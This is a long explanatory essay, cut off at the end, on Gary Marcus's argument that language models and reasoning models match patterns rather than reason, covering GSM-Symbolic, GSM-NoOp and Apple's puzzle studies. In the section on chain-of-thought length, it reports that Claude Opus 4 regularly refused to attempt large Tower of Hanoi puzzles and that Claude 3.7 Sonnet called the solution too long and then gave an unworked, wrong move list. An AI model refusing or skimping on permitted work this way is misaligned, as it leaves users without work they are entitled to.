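# Gary Marcus on whether large language models and reasoning models truly reason

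## What does Marcus mean when he says that language models do not reason?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Since the 1990s he has argued that the common kinds of neural network pick up patterns from their training examples without learning the general rules behind them, and he now makes the same argument about ChatGPT and its rivals.

These products run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, is an LLM that has been trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), and writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Marcus holds that reasoning models have the same defect as plain LLMs.

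Marcus defines reasoning fairly narrowly. He uses "formal reasoning" to mean symbol manipulation, which is applying rules to variables so that a rule works for any value the variable takes, as in algebra or a computer program. Someone who knows that y = x + 2 can work out y for a value of x they have never seen. Pattern matching is answering based on similarity to training examples, without a general rule. The two can be very hard to tell apart on familiar cases, because both give the right answer. The difference shows under distribution shift, when a model faces cases that differ from those in its training.

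### Copying binary numbers

The argument goes back to Marcus's *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). Eliminative connectionism was the view that psychologists could explain the mind with networks of simple connected units, without symbols or rules. Marcus tested it with the seemingly trivial task of copying a binary number. Each input and output unit stands for one digit (on for 1, off for 0), and the output should match the input.

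Marcus trained a network on all 1,024 possible ten-digit binary inputs, and it mastered the task. He then trained it on even numbers only, which in binary always end in 0. Given an odd number, the network still put 0 at the end. In a later four-digit version, the network generally answered 1110 when given 1111. Adults he asked informally answered 1111. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help.

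The cause lies in back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts the strength (the weight) of each connection after each example. For a connection into an output unit, the adjustment is

Δw = η × (t − o) × o(1 − o) × a

where η is the learning rate, t the target for that output unit, o its actual output, and a the activity of the unit at the other end of the connection. No other output unit appears in the formula. Nine units may have learned to copy perfectly, and the tenth gets nothing from it. Its own target was 0 in every example, so training only ever pushed it towards staying off. The input side has a matching problem: the last input unit was always off, and since the adjustment for its connections also contains its activity as a factor, those connections never changed at all.

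Marcus said that the network had not made a mathematical error. The last digit was never 1 in training, so 0 is a reasonable guess, though not the one people make. More examples of the same kind would not fix this. He wrote that a network of this sort could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. His proof concerns what happens outside the "training space", his term for the region of inputs built wholly from feature values seen in training.

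The failure depends on the architecture. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the task with five digits. A simple network again failed on the odd numbers, but a convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every position, generalized. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) argues that people find the task so easy because the identity function stands out to them, whereas a network is given no correspondence between its separate input and output spaces. Marcus had already allowed in 1998 that an architecture with symbol manipulation built in might escape the problem.

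Adults might copy the last digit because they have had years of schooling, but seven-month-old infants have had none. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played infants two minutes of three-word "sentences" with either an ABA pattern ("ga na ga", "li ti li") or an ABB pattern. The infants then heard twelve sentences of entirely new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", half of which broke the familiar pattern. The researchers timed how long each infant looked at a flashing light beside the speaker, and 15 of 16 looked longer during the sentences that broke the pattern. Memory for particular syllables cannot explain this, since the syllables were new. A follow-up compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled word, and ruled out the possibility that infants were simply noticing the doubling. Psychologists later disputed whether the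 infants had learned a rule or some subtler statistical regularity.

*The Algebraic Mind* (2001) generalized from these results to argue that the mind has machinery for variables and for operations over them, and that an adequate model of the mind needs such machinery too. The book is milder than Marcus's reputation suggests. He wrote, "I am not an anti-connectionist", and aimed his objections at one family of networks. In the third chapter, *Relations between Variables* (2003 edition), he grants that multilayer networks can represent rules. With the right weights, a network that copies digits has essentially the same wiring as a copying circuit on a chip. But he objects that back-propagation does not find those weights unless the examples cover every input and output unit. He argued that a system that generalizes as people do must keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations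 between variables, bind a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and extract such relations from examples.

### Four claims in one

Marcus often makes four claims together when he writes about LLMs. The division into four is not his, but it is useful because different evidence bears on each claim.

- Mechanism: LLMs lack operations over variables.
- Generalization: they fail under distribution shift.
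- Reliability: nobody can trust them to be right every time.
- Remedy: artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, will need neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic parts such as code, logic or a proof checker.

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, covers most of these in a few lines. His example is MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT at the time, and its score fell as the numbers grew. A pocket calculator would score 100% at every size. Marcus concluded that the model was "generalizing by similarity" (generalization), that an LLM never arrives at the algorithm for multiplication (mechanism), and that we should therefore never trust pure LLMs (reliability). He added that a hybrid might well work.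 A year later, in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, a post about Apple's GSM-Symbolic paper, Marcus wrote that nobody could build reliable agents "on this foundation" and called neurosymbolic AI "likely a necessary condition" for progress.

One of these claims can be true while another is false, though. A table listing the right move for each of the 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board is always correct but uses no variables, so a system can be reliable without operations over variables. People do have variables, according to Marcus, but still make mistakes in long multiplication. And if a network learned operations over variables from data alone, the case for adding symbolic parts by hand would weaken. Marcus seems to accept this last possibility, since he writes in a note at the end of his 2023 post that his work will be done when the field works out how to learn algebraic abstractions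 from data reliably.

His generalization claim has also changed since 1998. The original proof covered inputs with a feature value that never occurred in training. LLMs rarely encounter such inputs, because their software splits even an invented word like "blicket" into pieces that the model has seen many times. The 1998 paper expressly left open how well networks perform inside the training space. By 2023 Marcus was describing large multiplications as a part of that space that the training data cover "less densely". This is a reasonable claim about MathGLM, but it is an empirical claim about sparse data that the 1998 algebra does not prove, so the case against LLMs has to rest on tests of LLMs.

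Marcus connects the dispute to AI safety through reliability. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, his 2025 response to Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking", he wished good luck to anyone who hoped to reach "alignment" or "safety" without reliability. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) He would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that cannot do arithmetic. He worries that users may see a model succeed on small, easy cases and believe it has a general solution when it has none, so good results in the laboratory are a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar cases outside it. This is a good reason to consider reliability necessary for safety, but reliability is not sufficient, since a system could reason without error towards a goal nobody wanted.

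### Looking inside the models

The mechanism claim is about what happens inside a network, and researchers now have tools to check it. Modern LLMs are transformers, an architecture that did not exist when Marcus wrote his book. The characteristic component of a transformer is the attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied tasks built from templates, such as a two-line program that sets α to 1 and β to −1 and then prints one of them. A network trains on programs with some variable names and is tested on programs with names it has never seen. They proved that no amount of training data is enough for the older, fully connected networks, so Marcus was right about his original target. They also proved that transformers can learn these tasks if there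 are enough training examples and they are diverse enough. Up to a constant factor, a transformer's error is at most √(log(1/δ)/n) + √(1/ρ), with a probability that approaches 1 − δ as the data grow, where n is the number of training examples and ρ measures their diversity (it is high when no symbol fills the slots much more often than the rest).

The transformer succeeds when the answer is a number, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues showed that large transformers fail when the answer is an unseen symbol that the network must copy. Marcus could fairly cite this failure, which resembles his own network's failure on the last digit. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head fixes it. The proofs also concern very simple transformers, and the positive result covers only a single layer of enormous width in which only the final weights change. They establish what the architecture can learn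 in principle but provide little evidence about what any commercial model has learned.

That requires looking inside a real LLM. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, what amounts to a written version of the infant study. Each prompt contained two complete ABA or ABB examples built from randomly chosen tokens, then a third with its last item missing. The model filled in the missing item correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens were arbitrary, associations between particular words could not have helped.

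They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within an example and tag each by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers retrieve the token that fills that role in the current example. In programming terms, these steps resemble assigning tokens to variables, applying a rule over those variables and looking up a variable's value.

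To check that the heads really do this, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same token had role A in one and role B in the other, then copied the activity of selected heads from one prompt to the other. The model's prediction moved towards the answer implied by the copied role. Switching off the most important heads quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Starting instead with the least important heads in the same layers, the researchers had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

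The unqualified claim that "LLMs have no operations over variables" looks false, at least for this task. Yang and colleagues see the result as evidence against the claim that networks need innate symbol machinery, a view they attribute to Marcus's 2001 book, among others. They also see it as support for the older idea that human-like abstraction needs symbols of some kind, innate or learned. They leave open how far the result generalizes. They studied one model on one very short task, and ran the transplants on 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, so we can't infer that models use similar heads to produce a long mathematical argument.

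Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such mechanisms come from. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and measured a "flip rate", which is how often swapping the internal code for one role with the code for the other changes the network's answer to the one the opposite rule would give. The flip rate was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. Even a plain multilayer network with no attention, related to the ones Marcus criticized in 1998, reached 100% in all five runs. This doesn't refute his proof, because the test prompts used the same vocabulary as the training prompts. It does suggest that varied data can achieve much of what Marcus wanted a different architecture for.

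Another of Li and Webb's experiments fits Marcus's view better. Each token appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, so a network could succeed by remembering which was which. Networks trained this way had near-perfect scores on familiar material and a flip rate near zero, and those with a small vocabulary failed once Li and Webb reversed the roles. So we can't tell from a high score alone whether a network has learned the rule or a shortcut. An LLM may well have the rule for some subjects and shortcuts for others.

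The symbols found in language models are also only approximate. The role tags in Llama3-70B retain some information about the particular token. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (2022) sets a stricter standard, under which a system has a truly abstract rule only if it holds the rule separately from the component that handles the specific input. Llama partly meets that standard. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports hidden symbolic structure in a wide range of models, but concludes that networks implement symbol systems only approximately. The structure takes the form of tensor products, which bind a value to a variable by multiplying two lists of numbers. Marcus discussed tensor products in 2001 as a possible way to bind variables, but warned that binding alone is not yet an operation.

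Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, add that the circuits researchers find are often brittle. One that works out who receives the drink in "John gave a drink to" breaks after small changes in syntax. They also argue that if networks now show the flexible behavior once taken as proof of symbols in the human mind, that behavior is weaker evidence for such symbols than it was, and so is the infant study. Yang's findings partly restore the study's value as evidence, since the network that passes the infants' test appears to have developed its own variables.

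If a model's variables are only approximate, so that its representation of a role still depends slightly on the word that fills it, then changing the names in a problem should sometimes change the answer. In GSM-Symbolic, Apple's researchers made this kind of change to grade-school math problems.

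## Did Apple's grade-school math test show that models only match patterns?

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It became a standard test of mathematical reasoning in language models. Because it is popular, its questions may have ended up in the models' training data (data contamination), in which case a model could score well partly from memory.

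In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) got around this by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates. In one question, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, which makes 48 toys. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 14 balls. The template replaces the name, the relative and the numbers with variables, and requires the parts to add up to the total. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. They ran 25 models on these versions, ranging from open models with two billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

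The design suits Marcus's argument well. Anyone who solves Sophie's problem by algebra should be able to solve every version of it.

### Names, numbers and extra clauses

Many of the smaller models did worse on the new versions. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma2-9b got 87% of the original questions right but averaged 79.1% on the variants. For six open models, Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and the numbers separately. Changing only the names did not lower scores on average. Five of the six models scored slightly higher than on the originals, and the sixth lost 0.6 points. Changing only the numbers lowered Gemma2-9b's score to 83.1%.

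They also made the questions longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the answer becomes $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which leaves $18. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Gemma2-9b and three OpenAI models. The last column covers GSM-NoOp, a version of the test with an irrelevant clause.

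| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and o1-mini did better than on the 100 original questions used to make the templates. (Apple's researchers wrote that all models drop, but o1-mini drops only in comparison with the full GSM8K test set.) o1-preview did slightly better with two extra clauses than with none. So it is hard to believe that these models had simply memorized GSM8K. The researchers proposed a looser kind of pattern matching, in which models can match abstract reasoning steps as well as words. That hypothesis is more plausible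 but much harder to test, because a model that matches sufficiently abstract steps will get the variants right too.

### Oliver's kiwis

Each GSM-NoOp question contains a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. The name comes from "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are a bit smaller than average. The model has to work out how many kiwis he has.

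The right sum is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88, even though their size doesn't affect the count, and got 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

o1-preview made a similar mistake with a shopping list. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291. The model took off 10% and answered $261.90.

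Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen training problems in which a similar remark did call for subtraction, and so turned the remark into an operation without understanding it. Every model lost accuracy, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell furthest, from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0%.

### What Marcus concluded

In October 2024, Marcus called the paper's kiwi-style test "particularly damning" and noted that Robin Jia and Percy Liang had found a similar weakness to distracting text in 2017. He thought these results and o1's failures at planning, multiplication and chess formed a pattern too systematic to dismiss as a few individual errors. He added, "I strongly believe the current results are robust."

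Marcus also quoted a line by Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's senior author, that "changing names can alter results by ~10%". The figure probably describes the gap between a model's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of the test, rather than an average drop of ten points, because the average score barely moved when only names changed. Gemma2-9b's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the renamed versions, and one would expect 50 draws from such a distribution to span about nine points.

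Apple's data bear most directly on Marcus's claim about reliability. A system that charges last year's prices can't be trusted with accounts, whatever causes the mistake. The data also bear on generalization, because changing a problem's numbers is a mild distribution shift and adding an irrelevant clause is probably a larger one. They are only indirect evidence about mechanism, because a model could have operations over variables and still choose the wrong operation. Apple ran no neurosymbolic system, so the data don't test Marcus's remedy.

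### Did the scores really fall?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalyzed Apple's published scores. They first examined the variation in scores between the 50 versions, which Apple's researchers had found surprising. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, chance alone gives its total score a variance of N × p × (1 − p). For Gemma2-9b, which scored 79.1%, this formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the observed standard deviation was 3. By the same formula, variance grows as a score falls towards 50%, so its growth on longer questions is not a sign that pattern matching is getting harder.

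The fall in the average has a similar problem. Apple's significance test treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, but that score comes from only 100 questions. Gemma2-9b's 87% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%, which barely includes its average on the variants. When Ivanova and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change, three did significantly worse and one did significantly better. Pooling seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a real drop (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family, 0.078 with the smallest).

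In an appendix to the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. A student who has mastered grade-school math but not high-school math will score 50% every time on a test with ten questions of each kind. They argue that a true reasoner who solves a question should likewise always solve the renamed version, and one who fails it should always fail the renamed version, but Gemma2-9b doesn't behave this way.

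The argument is reasonable for formal reasoning, since a rule over variables should work the same whatever the names are. But it supports the claim about consistency, not the claim that average scores fall. The paper also assumes that people would show almost no variation on such questions, but it did not test any people.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models to get each model's answer to every question. They could then use a regression that lets each template have its own difficulty. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but the change was statistically significant for only eight. After a correction for running 20 tests, it was significant only for Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

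The rerun also casts doubt on some of Apple's numbers. Apple's table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8b the same score on the variants (74.6%), and likewise for Gemma-7b (25.6%), which looks like a copying error. Two of the four significant changes that Ivanova and colleagues found depend on these rows. In the rerun, the base version of Llama3-8b did worse on the variants instead of better, and the base version of Gemma-7b hardly changed.

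Contamination may explain why nearly all the models did a little worse, but the variants also contain larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the Sophie template, where the total ranges from 100 to 500 but was 62 in the original problem. They estimated that the larger range would lower the score of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, by about 4.5 points through addition errors alone, close to its actual drop of 5.9. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger across the whole dataset. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

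Apple's researchers had checked for this and thought arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the drops, at least the big ones on longer questions. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K, 98.3% on the variants and 97.1% on questions with two added clauses. Errors at that rate can't explain a fall in accuracy to 41.8%. But questions with more steps are also harder for people, so that fall is weak evidence of pattern matching.

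Długosz and colleagues do not count arithmetic slips as failures of reasoning, but Marcus would, because by his definition formal reasoning gives the right answer however large the numbers are. A model that adds correctly up to 100 but slips at 500 has the defect he describes. The larger numbers are therefore stronger evidence against Apple's explanation than against his.

A result from the same researchers gives some support to Marcus's remedy, neurosymbolic AI. When they had the eight affected models write a short, structured Python program and ran it on a computer, the drop was no longer significant for any of them, and all eight scored higher on the variants than they had with the original prompt. A language model that uses an interpreter for arithmetic is a simple neurosymbolic system. But the result also suggests that some of these models had understood the problem well enough and needed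 help mainly with the arithmetic.

Both reanalyses correct the 2024 result but don't show how newer models would do. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the irrelevant clauses, and the largest model they included had 27 billion parameters.

### Irrelevant or ambiguous?

The statistical objections don't apply to GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on it, and they considered it the most interesting part of Apple's paper.

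They also found Apple's interpretation odd. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. Phi-3-medium improved only from 29.4% to 30.2%, which the Apple researchers took as a sign of a deeper problem with reasoning. But a model could have reached the right answer just by copying the pattern of the eight solutions, so the result suggests, if anything, that Phi-3-medium matched patterns too little. A weaker model, Mistral-7b, rose from 16.2% to 62.5%.

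Another explanation is that the models treat the clause as a hint. People who write word problems usually include details for a reason, and some of Apple's added clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donations, but a careful reader might wonder whether to subtract them.

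Independent researchers tested this idea in 2026. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's paper. They then had GPT-5.5 label each clause and kept only the 117 labeled truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

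The GPT-4o result matters most for the 2024 paper, because the replication used the version of the model that was current at the time. It suggests that much of GPT-4o's 32-point drop came from ambiguous questions, but it is far from conclusive, because the filter kept only 12% of the questions and no human panel checked its labels. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36%. The two auditors agreed only modestly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), although the drop disappeared with either auditor's selection of questions.

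A model may also be most likely to call a clause irrelevant when models find it easy to ignore, so the filter could remove hard questions along with unclear ones. Some removals were clearly right, such as that of a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had really been worth two points each. But the filter also rejected a clause about last month's sale price, which closely resembles the inflation problem that o1-preview got wrong. The word "now" is not ambiguous there. Without Apple's own questions, nobody can say how many of them would have passed the filter.

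Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, rebuilt the test with more human involvement. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that was plausible but did not change the answer. As a control, the researchers wrote neutral filler of the same length containing the same numbers. Llama-3.3-70B still answered many questions wrong, including 346 that it answered correctly with the filler. So extra text and numbers are not enough to explain the failures. Some of the chosen clauses may still have been ambiguous, since the researchers wanted clauses that were hard to ignore.

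They then looked inside the model. By layer 22 of 80, the names and objects in the story were no longer detectable at the position where the model was about to answer. The model had selected the operations by layer 36, and it inserted the particular numbers around layer 40. The irrelevant clause caused errors while the model was selecting the operations. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads that counteracted the wrong selection fixed 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads elsewhere. Qu and Gomes conclude that one step fails, rather than reasoning as a whole. This counts against the strong reading of Apple's result, that the model never had a procedure and only matched surface features, but it is consistent with Marcus's claim about reliability.

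The near-zero drops for the two Claude models suggest that the strongest systems now ignore plainly irrelevant clauses, though the same doubts about the filter apply. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on harder problems, taken from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, and altered the text in 14 ways. The frontier models held up well, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% under some of the alterations.

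## What did Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles show about reasoning models?

GSM-Symbolic could make a problem only a clause or two longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same Apple researchers, used four puzzles instead. The researchers wanted problems that could grow much larger without changing the rules and that were less likely than popular math tests to suffer from data contamination.

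- Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping has a row of n red checkers, an empty space and n blue checkers. The player swaps the two colors by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing has n actors and their n agents, who share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
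- Blocks World has stacks of lettered blocks, which the player rearranges into a target stack by moving only the top blocks.

Most of the argument was about Tower of Hanoi. To move N discs, the player moves the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same rule works for any number of discs, so the puzzle is a natural test of Marcus's claim that LLMs lack such rules.

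The researchers compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained even one illegal move.

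On small puzzles the plain models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. On large ones the accuracy of both fell to near zero, which is the accuracy collapse. Claude's thinking mode solved almost all of the five-disc puzzles, just under 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none of the eight-disc puzzles.

The models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle but began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the answer and then kept going. In one trace for a two-disc tower, it solved the puzzle in three moves and repeated the same solution six times.

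Finally, the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. This barely helped, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

### Marcus's "knockout blow"

Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". He thought it showed the same failure under distribution shift that he had described since 1998. He credited the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who had found similar problems in o1. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead researchers, told him that the models failed even though they only had to follow the algorithm's steps. Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI were "truly remote".

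He also conceded that many people fail with eight discs too. But he answered that we invented computers to do this kind of long, tedious work reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, a limit that computers shouldn't have.

This is a reasonable standard for AGI, but failing it doesn't show that the models can't reason. Someone who loses track at move 90 may still understand the puzzle. Mirzadeh himself argued that the evidence was the models' illogical process, not just their limits.

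### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared rebuttal began as a joke. Alex Lawsen produced it with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which did most of the writing and was originally listed as an author. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen later admitting that he had intended "obvious satire" and realized he'd "messed up" when people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the rebuttal an "error-ridden joke".

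The original comment's worst error was to assume that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, models would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven discs, which would explain the collapse. The corrected version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) allows ten tokens per move, so the limit leaves room for 12 or 13 discs. The solution for eight discs needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

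Marcus had already made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He granted that a 12-disc solution was too long for some models and that Apple should have dealt with the problem, but 255 moves fit easily. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all towers of more than 12 discs. They added that the first wrong move comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

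A better version of the objection is that the models could have written more but declined to. One AI researcher reran the Hanoi test and read the outputs. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say the solution was too long to write by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. This is a more ordinary explanation for the shrinking chains of thought than the "fundamental scaling limitation" that Apple's researchers suggested, and they don't address it in their replies to critics. But it doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, because the behavior appeared only with nine or more.

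In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models failed because the answers were too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then gave it the resulting position and asked for a few more. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs on and often shuffling discs back and forth without breaking a rule. The researchers ran only ten trials at each size, but the result suggests that long answers were at most part of the problem.

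### The puzzles with no solution

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The first version of Apple's paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but a boat that size can get no more than five pairs across. The models scored zero for failing to solve these puzzles.

The revised paper leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their finding stands, because most models already collapsed with three pairs, where the solution takes just 11 crossings. The models typically made their first mistake at about the fourth crossing.

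Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases, and it had little trouble with three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. So the collapse at three pairs in the models Apple tested was not a general limit on reasoning models.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because with a four-seat boat the solver can repeatedly send two pairs across and have one pair bring the boat back, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Still, a model that repeats this correctly is following a rule for almost as many moves as the eight-disc tower requires. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences work and the solver has to search for one.

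Some of the evidence on this puzzle favors Marcus's view that the models rely on pattern matching. The researcher who reran the Hanoi test also found that models did much better with three pairs when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes a model's final answer was right even though its chain of thought failed, which suggests that it had memorized the solution.

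Lawsen made a smaller point about Blocks World that also seems correct. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator accepted either. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### Is reasoning all or nothing?

The same researcher objected that critics like Marcus treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks, even though people rely heavily on rules of thumb. On this view, a learner first memorizes examples, then picks up shallow shortcuts and later finds deeper ones that work more widely, so we should ask how widely a model's shortcuts work. The researcher doubted they could write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake, and said they would write a program instead.

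Marcus has a fair answer on reliability. He wrote that bigger models may do better, but nobody knows in advance how big is big enough, so users have to test everything.

This is weaker as an argument about mechanism, because a model could have the right rule and still make mistakes when applying it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models Apple tested did this. They distinguish planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out). The models began correctly and kept going for many moves, so they seem to have had a workable plan.

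This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models probably knew the Hanoi algorithm already. Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, which is less familiar. But their Checker Jumping algorithm tells the model to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. The Hanoi algorithm specifies the moves, so the models' failure to benefit from it is better evidence.

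### How far do small errors explain the collapse?

If a model gets each move right with a fixed probability p, regardless of its earlier moves, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^(2^N − 1).

| Accuracy per move | 7 discs (127 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would still rarely solve the eight-disc puzzle. So a model can score near zero even if it is very good at each step.

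But a fixed error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, it should have solved about 0.8^(255/127), or 64%, of those with eight, but it solved almost none. It also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. Claude must have made mistakes more often on the larger puzzles, so the number of moves alone doesn't explain its failures.

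Apple's researchers tested whether random sampling contributed to the models' errors. A language model normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight discs at temperature zero. It did slightly better with normal sampling, solving 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsing at nine discs.

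This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not small errors within the network. If those errors give a wrong move the highest probability, a model at temperature zero will choose it every time, whereas random sampling will sometimes pick the right one.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose such a mechanism. At each step a model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over a long text until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. For a task of length c, they predict an accuracy of

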